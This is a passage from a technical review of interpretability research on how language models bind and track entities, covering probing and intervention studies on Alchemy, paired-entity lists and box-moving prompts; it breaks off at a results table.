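Li and colleagues ran an interchange intervention on Alchemy to test whether the models use this information. For example, the first beaker might hold 2 units of red liquid and the second 3 units of green.

1. The researchers write two texts with the same opening description. Text A ends with an instruction to drain 2 from the first beaker, and text B with an instruction to drain 3 from the second. Each text therefore empties a different beaker.
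2. They run the encoder on both texts.
3. In the output for text A, they replace the vectors at "the second beaker has 3 green" with the vectors at the same words in text B. The result represents a situation that neither text describes, in which both beakers are empty.
4. The decoder, which produces the model's output, generates the next instruction from these spliced vectors.
5. A program checks whether someone could carry out that instruction if both beakers were empty. An instruction to pour from either of them, for example, would fail.

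The results for T5 are below, as percentages of the instructions it generated.

| Input to the decoder | Consistent with text A | Consistent with text B | Consistent with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 93.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| Text B | 37.9 | 87.2 | 29.1 |
| Spliced | 86.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |

Splicing roughly doubled the share of instructions that were consistent with both texts. For BART, the share was 57.7% with splicing, compared with 20.4% with text A and 16.1% with text B.

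For this experiment, Li and colleagues used models trained on the machine-generated instructions and did not intervene on TextWorld. The causal evidence therefore covers only template text, and the evidence from human-written instructions comes only from probes.

Kim and Schuster also objected that every instruction in the experiment emptied a beaker. The model might have used the word "drain" to mark the beaker's description as "empty", without representing how much liquid was left. Ruling this out would require operations that do not reveal the final state, such as pouring part of one beaker's contents into another.

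### Tests of what the models write

Before Kim and Schuster published their reanalysis, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) had tested in *Baked-in State Probing* whether BART's predictions were consistent with the state of the beakers. They trained it on the human-written Alchemy instructions, as Li and colleagues had, and made an artificial test of 100 items. For each item, BART chose the most probable next sentence from 100 candidates, and the answer counted as correct if that instruction was possible in the current state. BART was correct 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for random choice.

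Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that the model was either not tracking the beakers or not using what it had tracked. A model of this kind could do the task, since BART chose a valid instruction 70% to 74% of the time, depending on the method, when they also trained it to write out the state of every beaker. Its accuracy on whole states reached 57.8%.

This is hard to reconcile with the intervention experiment, in which BART's next instruction was consistent with text A 96.2% of the time before any splicing. But the tasks differed. In the intervention, the model had been trained on template text and had to account for a single drained beaker. In the test by Toshniwal and colleagues, it had been trained on people's more varied wording and had to compare 100 fixed sentences. It may have favored sentences that were common in its training data, regardless of what the beakers held. With only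 100 items, the test could also have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as in the intervention.

Model output looked better in TextWorld. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, trained BART on 1,000 examples and found that the game program accepted 79.4% of the commands it produced. Adding state descriptions to the training data, given for half of the examples and inferred for the rest, raised this to 83.4%, about the same gain as adding 9,000 examples without descriptions. These scores are only indirect evidence that the model followed the game, because a command can be possible without much tracking. For example, a player can often walk through the same door whatever has happened to the objects.

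### Which findings survive

Some of the evidence for binding holds despite these objections. If "drain" had marked every beaker as empty, the output from text A alone would have avoided the second beaker as well as the first. Most of it did not, and replacing the vectors for the second beaker changed that. The encoder must therefore have linked the instruction to the description of the right beaker, and the decoder used the result. The probe gave similar results on human-written instructions. Its accuracy on newly emptied beakers, calculated from the published error rates, was above 80%, whereas a baseline that assumes no change would get all of them wrong. So the models seem to have represented which beaker had been emptied, but there is little evidence that they represented a new amount or colour.

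The study also makes a rare comparison between human-written and template text. When Li and colleagues trained and tested BART's probe on the template version of Alchemy, its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 88.2% for beakers and from 7.6% to 35.9% for whole states. With human-written instructions, the information was concentrated in the colour word, but with template text the probe could also read it from the amount and from the words that name the beaker. The two versions may also differ in which actions they contain, so the wording may not be the only cause. Still, a probe result from template text can overstate how easily a probe can read the same information from human-written instructions.

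Neither experiment tested whether one encoding works across different kinds of text, because each dataset had its own trained model and its own probe. The method also can't be applied unchanged to current left-to-right models, because their representations of the opening description can't reflect later events. Tang and colleagues instead looked at the last token of box prompts, where they could read the contents of the box in question but not the state of all the boxes.

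## Intervention experiments on lists of paired entities

Researchers have mostly studied how left-to-right models retrieve a binding by using text in which nothing changes, usually a list of pairs followed by a question about one of them. Programs generate nearly all of these lists from templates, so researchers who copy activations between prompts know which word each vector belongs to. Early experiments suggested that a model finds the answer mainly by its position in the list. That explanation works well for two or three pairs but fails for twenty.

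### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts such as one that says Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to link Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand", then finds the country whose tag matches Bob's. A model could instead store Bob's name in the vector at "Thailand", or store no link and look for the country nearest to "Bob" when asked.

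They number the pairs from 0 and write the activations at an entity *e* in pair *k* as Γ_E(*e*, *k*), and those at an attribute *a* as Γ_A(*a*, *k*). The functions Γ_E and Γ_A are called binding functions because they combine a word with a tag. The example has four such terms:

- Γ_E(Alice, 0) and Γ_A(France, 0)
- Γ_E(Bob, 1) and Γ_A(Thailand, 1)

According to the hypothesis, nothing else in these activations affects the answer. This leads to two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability and position independence. They tested both on LLaMA 30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters.

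Factorizability means that researchers can replace one word's activations without disturbing the other pair. Suppose a second text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". Its activations at "Italy" are Γ_A(Italy, 0), which carry the same tag as those at "France" in the first text. If researchers overwrite the activations at "France" with these, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. If the model had stored Carol's name at "Italy", the copy would leave Alice without a city. The results matched the prediction. When the researchers replaced both Alice and France, the model gave the new city for Carol, and its answers about Alice were spread roughly evenly over the possible cities.

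Position independence means that the model matches tags, not locations in the text. LLaMA adds position information inside each attention step, not to the residual stream, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people hardly affected the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a general preference for countries that appear later.

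In these experiments, the researchers kept the activations at all other words in the list fixed. The results therefore show how the model uses the stored vectors, but not how it computes them.

### Swapping the tags

A more direct test changes the tag and leaves the word alone. Feng and Steinhardt assume that a model simply adds the two together:

Γ_A(*a*, *k*) = *f*_A(*a*) + *b*_A(*k*)

Here *f*_A(*a*) represents the attribute and *b*_A(*k*) is the tag. Nobody can observe the tag separately, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. The researchers subtracted the activation at the first attribute from the activation at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries vary from text to text, so their contributions cancel out, leaving Δ_A = *b*_A(1) − *b*_A(0).

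In the example, adding Δ_A to the activations at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand" should swap their tags. Alice's tag would then match Thailand's, so the model should say that she lives in Bangkok. Swapping the tags on the two names should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs of tags should restore the original answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the original text, corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

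| Question about | No change | Attribute tags swapped | Entity tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

Random vectors of the same size left at least 97% of the answers unchanged. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide. On this kind of prompt, the tag is a separate quantity that the model relies on to match attributes to entities.

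Other vectors can serve as tags. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two tags and added back various combinations of the vectors they had found. The model recovered its accuracy if the new tags were far enough apart, but performed at chance if they were close together.

The swap worked in every sufficiently large model tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and worked better in larger models. It also worked when each statement linked three terms, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts".

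### Transfer between tasks, and an exception

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a model uses the same binding IDs across tasks. If it used a different set for each sentence pattern, studying the IDs in one pattern would tell us little about other kinds of text. They estimated the differences between binding IDs on one task, then used these to replace the differences in capital-city prompts with three pairs, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

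| Source of the tag differences | Typical wording | Accuracy on capital cities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 88 |
| Parallel | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 87 |
| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple. | 80 |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 71 |
| Biographies | About Alice: (a one-sentence biography) | 47 |
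| Random vectors | | 31 |

The "parallel" result shows that the tags do not depend on an entity and its attribute sharing a clause of their own, because each name is some distance from its country and next to another name. But all five tasks use the same instruction and the same layout of context, question and answer.

The biographies, which come from an existing dataset, are the least regular text in the study and produced the weakest transfer. The model may still have had tags for them, because the attribute is a whole sentence and the method tests for the tag at a single token. Replacing the name in a biography prompt worked as predicted, but replacing the first token of the biography did not. Descriptions in stories also often span several words, so the same method might miss a binding there.

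Feng and Steinhardt also found a format in which binding IDs do not explain the results. The prompt lists two labelled options and then gives a film review to classify:

> C: Negative
> A: Positive

In a second prompt, the labels are swapped, so "Negative" is option A. Copying only the activations at the end of "Negative" and the space after it from one prompt to the other almost completely reversed the model's choice of label. If those activations contained only the word and a tag for its pair, copying them should have had no effect, because "Negative" is in the first pair in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the label itself with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

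This test used a different model, the instruction-tuned Tulu 13B, because LLaMA 30B could not do the task, so the change of model may partly explain the result. The result still shows that binding IDs are not the only method language models use, even in templated text.

A study of small networks suggests that the training data affects which method a network learns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens, with a new pairing each time. The sequences were analogous to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Swapping the binding IDs changed the answer in every case when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but only 44% of the time when each token kept to one role throughout training. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the swap changed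 the answer 23% of the time.

Attention was not necessary either, since a simpler network without it, which received the whole sequence at once, also reached 100%. In this experiment, a large vocabulary favoured binding IDs, but consistent word roles did not. Ordinary text has a huge vocabulary and words that tend to keep the same roles, so we cannot predict from this experiment what a model trained on ordinary text will do with a story.

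### Ordering IDs

Feng and Steinhardt showed that tags distinguish one pair from another, but not what the tags represent. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely represent the pairs' order in the list. They used lists of seven boxes, such as one beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended each prompt with a query such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box label in the query and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' positions along one direction followed their order in the list. The researchers call a box's value in the small subspace that encodes this order its ordering ID.

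To test whether the model uses this value, they changed it. If **x** is the activation vector at the label of the first box, the edited vector is

**x*** = **x** + α*B*ᵀ(*B***x** + β*v*)

The matrix *B* projects the vector onto the ordering subspace, and *Bᵀ* maps the result back. The number *v* is the size of one step along the ordering direction, β is the number of steps, and α controls the strength of the edit. In one example, the seven objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The question was about the first box, and the edits had these effects:

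| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answer moved down the list, although it repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the model representing order on a continuous scale. Each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or jump over the next. They found similar ordering directions in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models.

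This finding is compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors that already contained their tags. An ordering ID is a tag the model has already computed by then, so it stays with the vector when the apparent position changes.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the ordering direction tracks a box's place in the list or the number of words before it. They put phrases of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list, which moved every box further along in the text but kept the boxes in the same order. The value along the ordering direction correlated strongly with a box's place in the list and hardly at all with the length of the added phrase.

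In another control, the researchers rewrote the lists so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The model encoded the order almost as strongly as before. An ordering ID can therefore match the second object with the second box, but it contains little information about whether the text relates them. A model can answer correctly without that information when every object in a list is in the corresponding box, but in a story two things often appear side by side without one being inside the other.

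Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only the words in the question. Their experiments do not show how the model assigns order while it reads the list.

### The attention heads that answer static box prompts

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the components that carry out the retrieval. Their prompts described seven boxes labeled with random letters and included no operations. The object comes before the box in the list ("The apple is in Box F") but after it in the question ("Box F contains the"), so the model cannot answer by continuing a phrase it has seen.

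With a search much like that of Tang and colleagues, and after removing heads that contributed little, the researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama 7B. Its four groups act in sequence:

1. Five Structure Reader heads act at the label "F" in the list and collect information from its clause.
2. Twenty Position Detector heads act at the label "F" in the question. They look back at the earlier "F" and copy information about its place in the list.
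3. Seven Position Transmitter heads copy this information to the last word of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads, also at the last word, use it to attend to "apple" and copy the object into the prediction.

Researchers who later studied how models track characters' beliefs called this kind of retrieval a lookback, because a pointer at a later token matches an address stored at an earlier one.

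The evidence for position comes from interchange interventions. When the researchers copied the position heads' output from a prompt about the third box in its list into a prompt about the first box in a different list, the model named the third object in the latter list. Prakash and colleagues could not establish what the Structure Readers do, and named these heads after the tokens they attend to.

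The study also compared Llama 7B with three models fine-tuned from it. To test the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 |
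| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, by a method that adds a small set of weights | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, with changes to all weights | 82 | 72 |

Circuits made of randomly chosen heads got almost nothing right, while the heads found in Llama 7B recovered between 88% and 100% of each model's accuracy. Interventions showed that these heads did the same jobs in all four models. Arithmetic training helped considerably on this task, although Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on mathematics in tasks where the contents of boxes change.

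The two models trained on arithmetic each had a larger circuit of 175 heads. Goat's included about three quarters of the original heads. When the researchers copied the output of Goat's Value Fetchers into Llama 7B, Llama became as accurate as Goat. Prakash and colleagues conclude that further training strengthened an existing mechanism rather than replacing it. They compared related models on the same prompts, so the result does not show that one model uses the same heads on different texts.

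The circuit also leaves out part of how Llama 7B does the task. If its 72 heads were all that mattered, removing one group of them would harm the circuit and the whole model equally. Without the Value Fetchers, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, but the whole model's was 19%. Without the Position Transmitters, the circuit's accuracy was 2% and the whole model's was 23%. Other heads must do some of the same work, either all the time or only when the usual ones are missing.

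The description of individual heads is also uncertain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the circuit to an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments. The system identified several Value Fetcher heads whose behaviour did not consistently match the published description. A simpler system, which interpreted a fixed set of results, also found such heads. Haklay and colleagues point out that a single label can be misleading when a head shows a pattern on only some inputs. If a head behaves inconsistently within one template, it is a poor basis for predicting how a model tracks entities in stories.

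### Position, the queried word and a direct pointer

All of these experiments used at most seven pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that the emphasis on position is a consequence of such short lists. They describe three ways in which a model could answer "What does Tim love?" after this list:

> Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea.

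With the positional mechanism, the model determines that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item in the fourth clause. With the lexical mechanism, it finds the clause containing the word "Tim" and retrieves the item there. With the reflexive mechanism, it already has a pointer to the answer, "tea", and uses that pointer to find the word in the list.

A left-to-right model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Because "tea" comes after "Tim", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain it, so the model cannot search for a name with "tea" attached. Instead, the model can store a pointer back to "Tim" in the vector at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve this pointer from the earlier "tea" and follow it to the name.

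On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a second prompt with the same words in different combinations:

> Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They run the model on this prompt and take the vector at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. They then put it in the same place in the run on the first prompt. The model's answer depends on which information in the vector it uses:

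| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | | tea |

In this design, the reflexive answer, "pie", is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the copied vector might contain the answer itself and not a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the first list. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied the vector from the next layer. The vector at the earlier layer must therefore have held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first list.

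Blocking attention gave further evidence that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms are different. To test the reflexive mechanism, the researchers stopped the queried word in the question from attending to the same word in the list, and the word after it, at layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. To test the lexical mechanism, they stopped the queried word from attending to any entity in the list at every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. These results fit the proposed explanation that the lexical mechanism needs only the queried word, while the reflexive mechanism has to get a pointer from the list.

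*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds separate subspaces for information about order and information about the queried word. These subspaces are in the query and key vectors, which determine where attention heads attend.

### Twenty groups of entities

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two of those tasks. A program generated every prompt from a template, and the prompts covered subjects such as music festivals, laboratory experiments and the contents of boxes. In nine of the tasks, each clause links three things, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question can be about any of them.

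With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, the model gave the positional answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers matched none of the three mechanisms but came from groups near that position, so the positional mechanism seems to locate middle groups only approximately.

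In the middle of the list, the other mechanisms had more influence. The model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in a clause, more on the lexical one when it was the last, and on both when it was the second of three. One would expect this pattern from left-to-right processing, in which only the last item's vector can reflect the rest of its clause.

Earlier researchers found such a strong effect of position because they used short lists. As the number of groups increased from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism became steadily weaker in the middle of the list. The pattern was similar when the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

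These percentages show how often a model gave the answer indicated by each mechanism when an intervention made the three conflict. They do not measure how often it uses each mechanism on an ordinary prompt. When the researchers made the positional mechanism indicate the same answer as the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave that answer. The positional mechanism may therefore contribute to many correct answers even where the model usually follows one of the others in a conflict.

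### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise their findings in a formula for the score that the model gives to the candidate answer in group *i*:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · *N*(*i* | *i*_P, σ(*i*_P)²) + *w*_lex[*i*_L] · **1**{*i* = *i*_L} + *w*_ref[*i*_R] · **1**{*i* = *i*_R}

The numbers *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The expression **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single group. *N* is a bell curve centred on *i*_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. The width of the curve depends on where in a list of *n* groups it is centred:

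σ(*i*_P) = α(*i*_P/*n*)² + β(*i*_P/*n*) + γ

In the example with Ann and the others, *i*_P = 2, *i*_L = 1 and *i*_R = 3. "Jam" gets the peak of the bell curve. "Ale" gets the lexical weight plus a smaller amount from the curve, and "pie" gets the reflexive weight plus a similar amount from the curve. "Tea", the correct answer to the original question, gets only a small amount from the edge of the curve.

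The researchers estimated the weights and the width from interventions on Gemma 2 2B, using the music task with 20 groups. For each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R, they averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so a perfect match scores 1. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of question.

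| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position points to exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, pointing to exactly one group | 0.44 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that their formula scores 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the earlier view that position alone determines the answer. Exact position does worse than equal probabilities because it puts all the probability on one group, which is often the wrong one. But much of the improvement comes from replacing the exact position with a bell curve, which raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76. Adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. So the results support both a less precise positional mechanism and the existence of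 the other two.

The formula is a plain sum, so it also leaves out interactions between the mechanisms. In the experiments, the lexical mechanism had a stronger effect when it pointed to a group near the positional mechanism's group, and a weaker effect when it pointed to one near the reflexive mechanism's group. The researchers also fitted the weights separately for each model and task they examined in this way, so the high score does not show that one set of weights would work for another kind of text.

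### Texts with more than one relation

In nearly all of these lists, each entity appears once before the question, in a clause with a fixed form. The entities therefore have the same order whether they are ranked by first mention, latest mention or clause. The experiments can show that the model has an ordering ID and uses it on this format, but not which of these three orders the ID represents.

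In the story about Ruth's letter, these orders differ. The coat is first mentioned after Ruth and the letter, then again after the cab and Colin. If a model gives the coat an ordering ID, that ID might reflect either mention. The opening sentence also names Ruth, her brother, the letter and the coat without regular clauses that pair them. The lexical mechanism would have a different problem, because the word "coat" in a question matches a word in the first sentence but none in the sentence about Colin.

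Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages of several sentences that give each person more than one attribute, as in "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin." Jose's place in a list of people is not enough to find "Berlin", because he is also linked to Austin. The passages read more like ordinary prose than the earlier lists, but they come from templates and from the language model GPT-4o mini.

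In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the researchers found that the vectors at the attributes form a grid. One direction corresponds to the order of the people and the other to the order of the relations, such as place of birth and current home. If Jose is the second person and current home is the second relation, then "Berlin", where Jose lives now, belongs in cell (2, 2).

The questions were analogies, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the passage says Sean lives in Perm. This wording avoids repeating a phrase that comes just before the answer. When the researchers moved the vector at "Berlin" towards another cell, the model's score for "Berlin" fell. When they shifted the relation number at the example answer in the question, the model favoured the attribute for the next relation. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, but random directions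 had little effect.

These passages also separate some kinds of order that coincide in a simple list. When the researchers kept the first person's attributes in their original order but shuffled those of the later people, the relation numbers still mostly followed the order in which the relations first appeared in the passage, rather than the word order of each later sentence. However, relations with similar meanings had similar positions in the grid, so the grid did not reflect counting alone.

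Directions that the researchers learned from passages about one subject, such as cities, were often less accurate on passages about another. Accuracy improved when they shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two subjects. A patch that works on one kind of passage may therefore fail on another, even if the model arranges its bindings similarly in both.

The researchers did not test their interventions on human-written text. On a dataset of real documents, they could identify the grid only in passages that resembled the examples they had used to find it. They also leave open how a model decides which entities to number, and what happens when something changes role. The coat in Ruth's story, for example, is first her brother's possession and then the letter's location.

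## Intervention experiments on prompts where objects move

When a text describes a move, a model could update its representation of the whole scene immediately, or it could combine the relevant sentences only when a question arrives. Take the text "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". If the model updates immediately, it would already represent Box 0 as empty at the end of the second sentence. Otherwise, it would work out what Box 1 holds at the last few words.

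In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) compare the first approach to a reader's situation model. Their experiments and those of Tang and colleagues mostly support the second approach, at least for lists of boxes. Programs generated all of their prompts from templates.

### Why a running record is difficult for a left-to-right model

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that because a new state depends on the old state and the latest sentence, a transformer has to compute it in a higher layer than the old one. If layer 6 computes a state at one word, layers 1 to 5 at later words cannot use it. Each update moves the state to a higher layer, and after enough updates the model runs out of layers.

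Some kinds of update avoid this because a model can combine many of them in one step instead of applying them one by one. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that the number of layers needed for one entity-tracking task grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes. They also note that transformers often postpone selecting information until they need it, which they can do because attention still has access to the whole text.

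A left-to-right model also cannot revise its representation of an earlier word after reading later ones, whereas the encoders in the 2021 probing study read in both directions. In the text games, Li and colleagues recovered 51.5% of complete final states from T5 using only the first mention of each object, and 58.6% using only the last mention.

The 2021 intervention, which copied the vectors for a beaker's opening description from one text to another, would have no effect in a left-to-right model because the vectors would be identical in both texts. Such a model can only represent an updated state at a later word.

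### Probes for every box and for one box

Tang and colleagues looked for that state in CodeLlama-13B and ran further checks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. They reworded Kim and Schuster's box task so that the object comes before the box in every phrase.

They trained linear probes on the vector at the last word of the prompt, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". The global probes predict where each object is, whichever box the question is about. The local probes predict only whether an object is in the box in question. The accuracies below are for CodeLlama-13B and include only objects that the text mentions.

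| Probes | Possible answers for each object | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | One of seven boxes, or none | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Local | In the box or not | Near 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Other probes accurately predicted whether the text had mentioned an object at all. So the last vector contains some information about the whole text, but this information is not organised by box. The researchers also tried the full stop after the last operation and the other words of the question, but the final "the" gave the best results.

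The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question and a probe can be right most of the time by answering "not in the box". Recall (the share of the box's objects that the probes found) and precision (the share of the objects they reported that were really there) are more informative. Recall was 36% and precision 9% at the box number, and they rose to 63% and 57% at the final "the", two words later. The contents of the box are therefore much easier to read at the final "the", but the probes still make many mistakes there.

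A model could also spread a running record over the text, storing the new contents of boxes at each operation that names them. Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box numbers inside the operations. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes had 88% accuracy but only 29% recall and 13% precision. In Llama 3.1 70B, recall was 51% and precision was 15%. These probes were trained only on the last layer, so an earlier layer may hold more information than they found.

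Tang and colleagues conclude that once the model has identified the relevant box, it combines the operations on that box in parallel rather than applying them one at a time. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, gains a watch and then loses the peach. If the model applied the operations one at a time, successive layers at the final "the" could represent the peach, then the peach and the watch, then the watch alone. Probes for the earlier states would then work best in earlier layers. They actually worked best in about the same layers as probes for the final state, though they worked less well. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B.

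One weakness of this evidence is that CodeLlama-13B is bad at the full task. Without worked examples, it listed the complete contents of a non-empty box correctly only 12.6% of the time after one operation. Its lack of a global record might therefore reflect failure at the task rather than a different method. Llama 3.1 70B reached 91.3% with two worked examples but 28.8% without examples, the format in which the researchers probed it. Many of the errors in that format concern empty boxes, which the models rarely described as empty. The test of the layers is less open to this objection because it used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

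### How a model adds an object to a box

A "Put" sentence creates a new binding, much as the opening description does. To compare the two, Tang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these:

> The fork is in Box 4, the drum is in Box 2 … Put the rope in Box 5. Put the lamp in Box 4. Box 4 contains the

> The vase is in Box 5, the belt is in Box 4 … Put the coin in Box 4. Put the sponge in Box 5. Box 4 contains the

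In the second prompt, the right answers are the belt, the second object in the description, and the coin, the first object in a "Put" sentence. The researchers copied the last word's vector in the middle layers from the second prompt into the first. The model then favoured the objects in the same positions in the first prompt, the drum and the rope. The vector carried two positions, one for each kind of sentence.

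The same directions carry the positions of the described objects and the "Put" objects. When the researchers learned a separate set of directions from each kind of object, the two sets overlapped heavily between layers 15 and 25. They also overlapped heavily at layers 30 to 40, where the vector carries the object's identity and no longer just its position.

The circuits for described objects and "Put" objects share few attention heads in their early stages. Each circuit has four stages, like the one Prakash and colleagues found for static lists. From the first stage to the last, the circuit for described objects has 10, 25, 26 and 45 heads, and the circuit for "Put" objects has 21, 40, 20 and 37.

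These experiments examine only the first object in the answer, which CodeLlama-13B got right 91% of the time on prompts with a single "Put". It gave the complete answer only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the described objects or only the added ones. The circuits explain how the model finds each object, but not how a model that succeeds at the task collects them all.

### How a model removes an object

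Removal is harder to study because the right answer depends on an object's absence. Tang and colleagues first compared otherwise identical prompts with and without a "Remove" sentence. For example, if the apple and the cake are in Box 0, "Remove the apple from Box 0" should make "apple" a less likely continuation of "Box 0 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the apple's score rose less than the others', so the apple fell in the ranking.

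The score for "apple" also fell, though by less, when the prompt described the apple being removed from Box 1 and the question was about Box 0. This suggests that removing an object lowers its score for every box, not only the box named in the sentence. But "apple" was never a correct answer for Box 0, so the drop doesn't cause an error, and this evidence is not decisive.

Stronger evidence came from erasing information inside the model. The researchers trained 700 probes, one for each object-box pair, to classify the pair as absent, present or removed. In early layers, the probes could classify the pair in a "Remove" sentence at both the object and the box number. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, one layer and one word at a time.

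Erasing them at the word "apple" in "Remove the apple from Box 0" often made the model list the apple again, along with the other objects in the box. Erasing them at the box number did not have this effect, and neither did reversing the signal there. So although the removal can be read from both words, the model uses only the signal at the object. For "Put" sentences, erasure worked best at the box number, where it made the model leave out the new object but still list the others.

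Word order helps explain why the removal tag is global. In "Remove the apple from Box 0", a left-to-right model computes the vector at "apple" before it reaches the box, so a tag on that word can mark the apple as removed but cannot encode which box it was removed from. A sentence such as "From Box 0, remove the apple" might produce a more specific tag, but Tang and colleagues put the object before the box in every phrase.

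In the standard box task, a global tag causes no errors. No two boxes contain the same kind of object, so a model can treat a removed apple as absent from every box without being wrong about another apple.

For a "Move" sentence, the model seems to combine the two operations, placing a removal tag on the object and a presence tag on the destination box's number. A purely global removal tag would also suppress the object when the model is asked about its new box, so the presence tag must be able to outweigh it.

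The researchers could not identify the attention heads that act on the removal tag. They also tested whether a "Remove" sentence passes on the object's position, as a "Put" sentence does, but copying the "Remove" sentence's activations from another prompt changed the answer as predicted only about 15% of the time.

### Three failures that follow from global removal

If removal ignores the box, a model should fail wherever an object is removed from one place but belongs in another. Tang and colleagues wrote templates for three such cases and generated 300 prompts for each:

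- Removal from the wrong box. The hat is in Box 3, the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- Two objects of the same kind. There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the pill from Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
- An object that comes back. The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and in what share of these failures erasing the removal tag at the single most effective layer restored it.

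| Case | CodeLlama-13B failures (%) | Repaired (%) | Llama 3.1 70B failures (%) | Repaired (%) |
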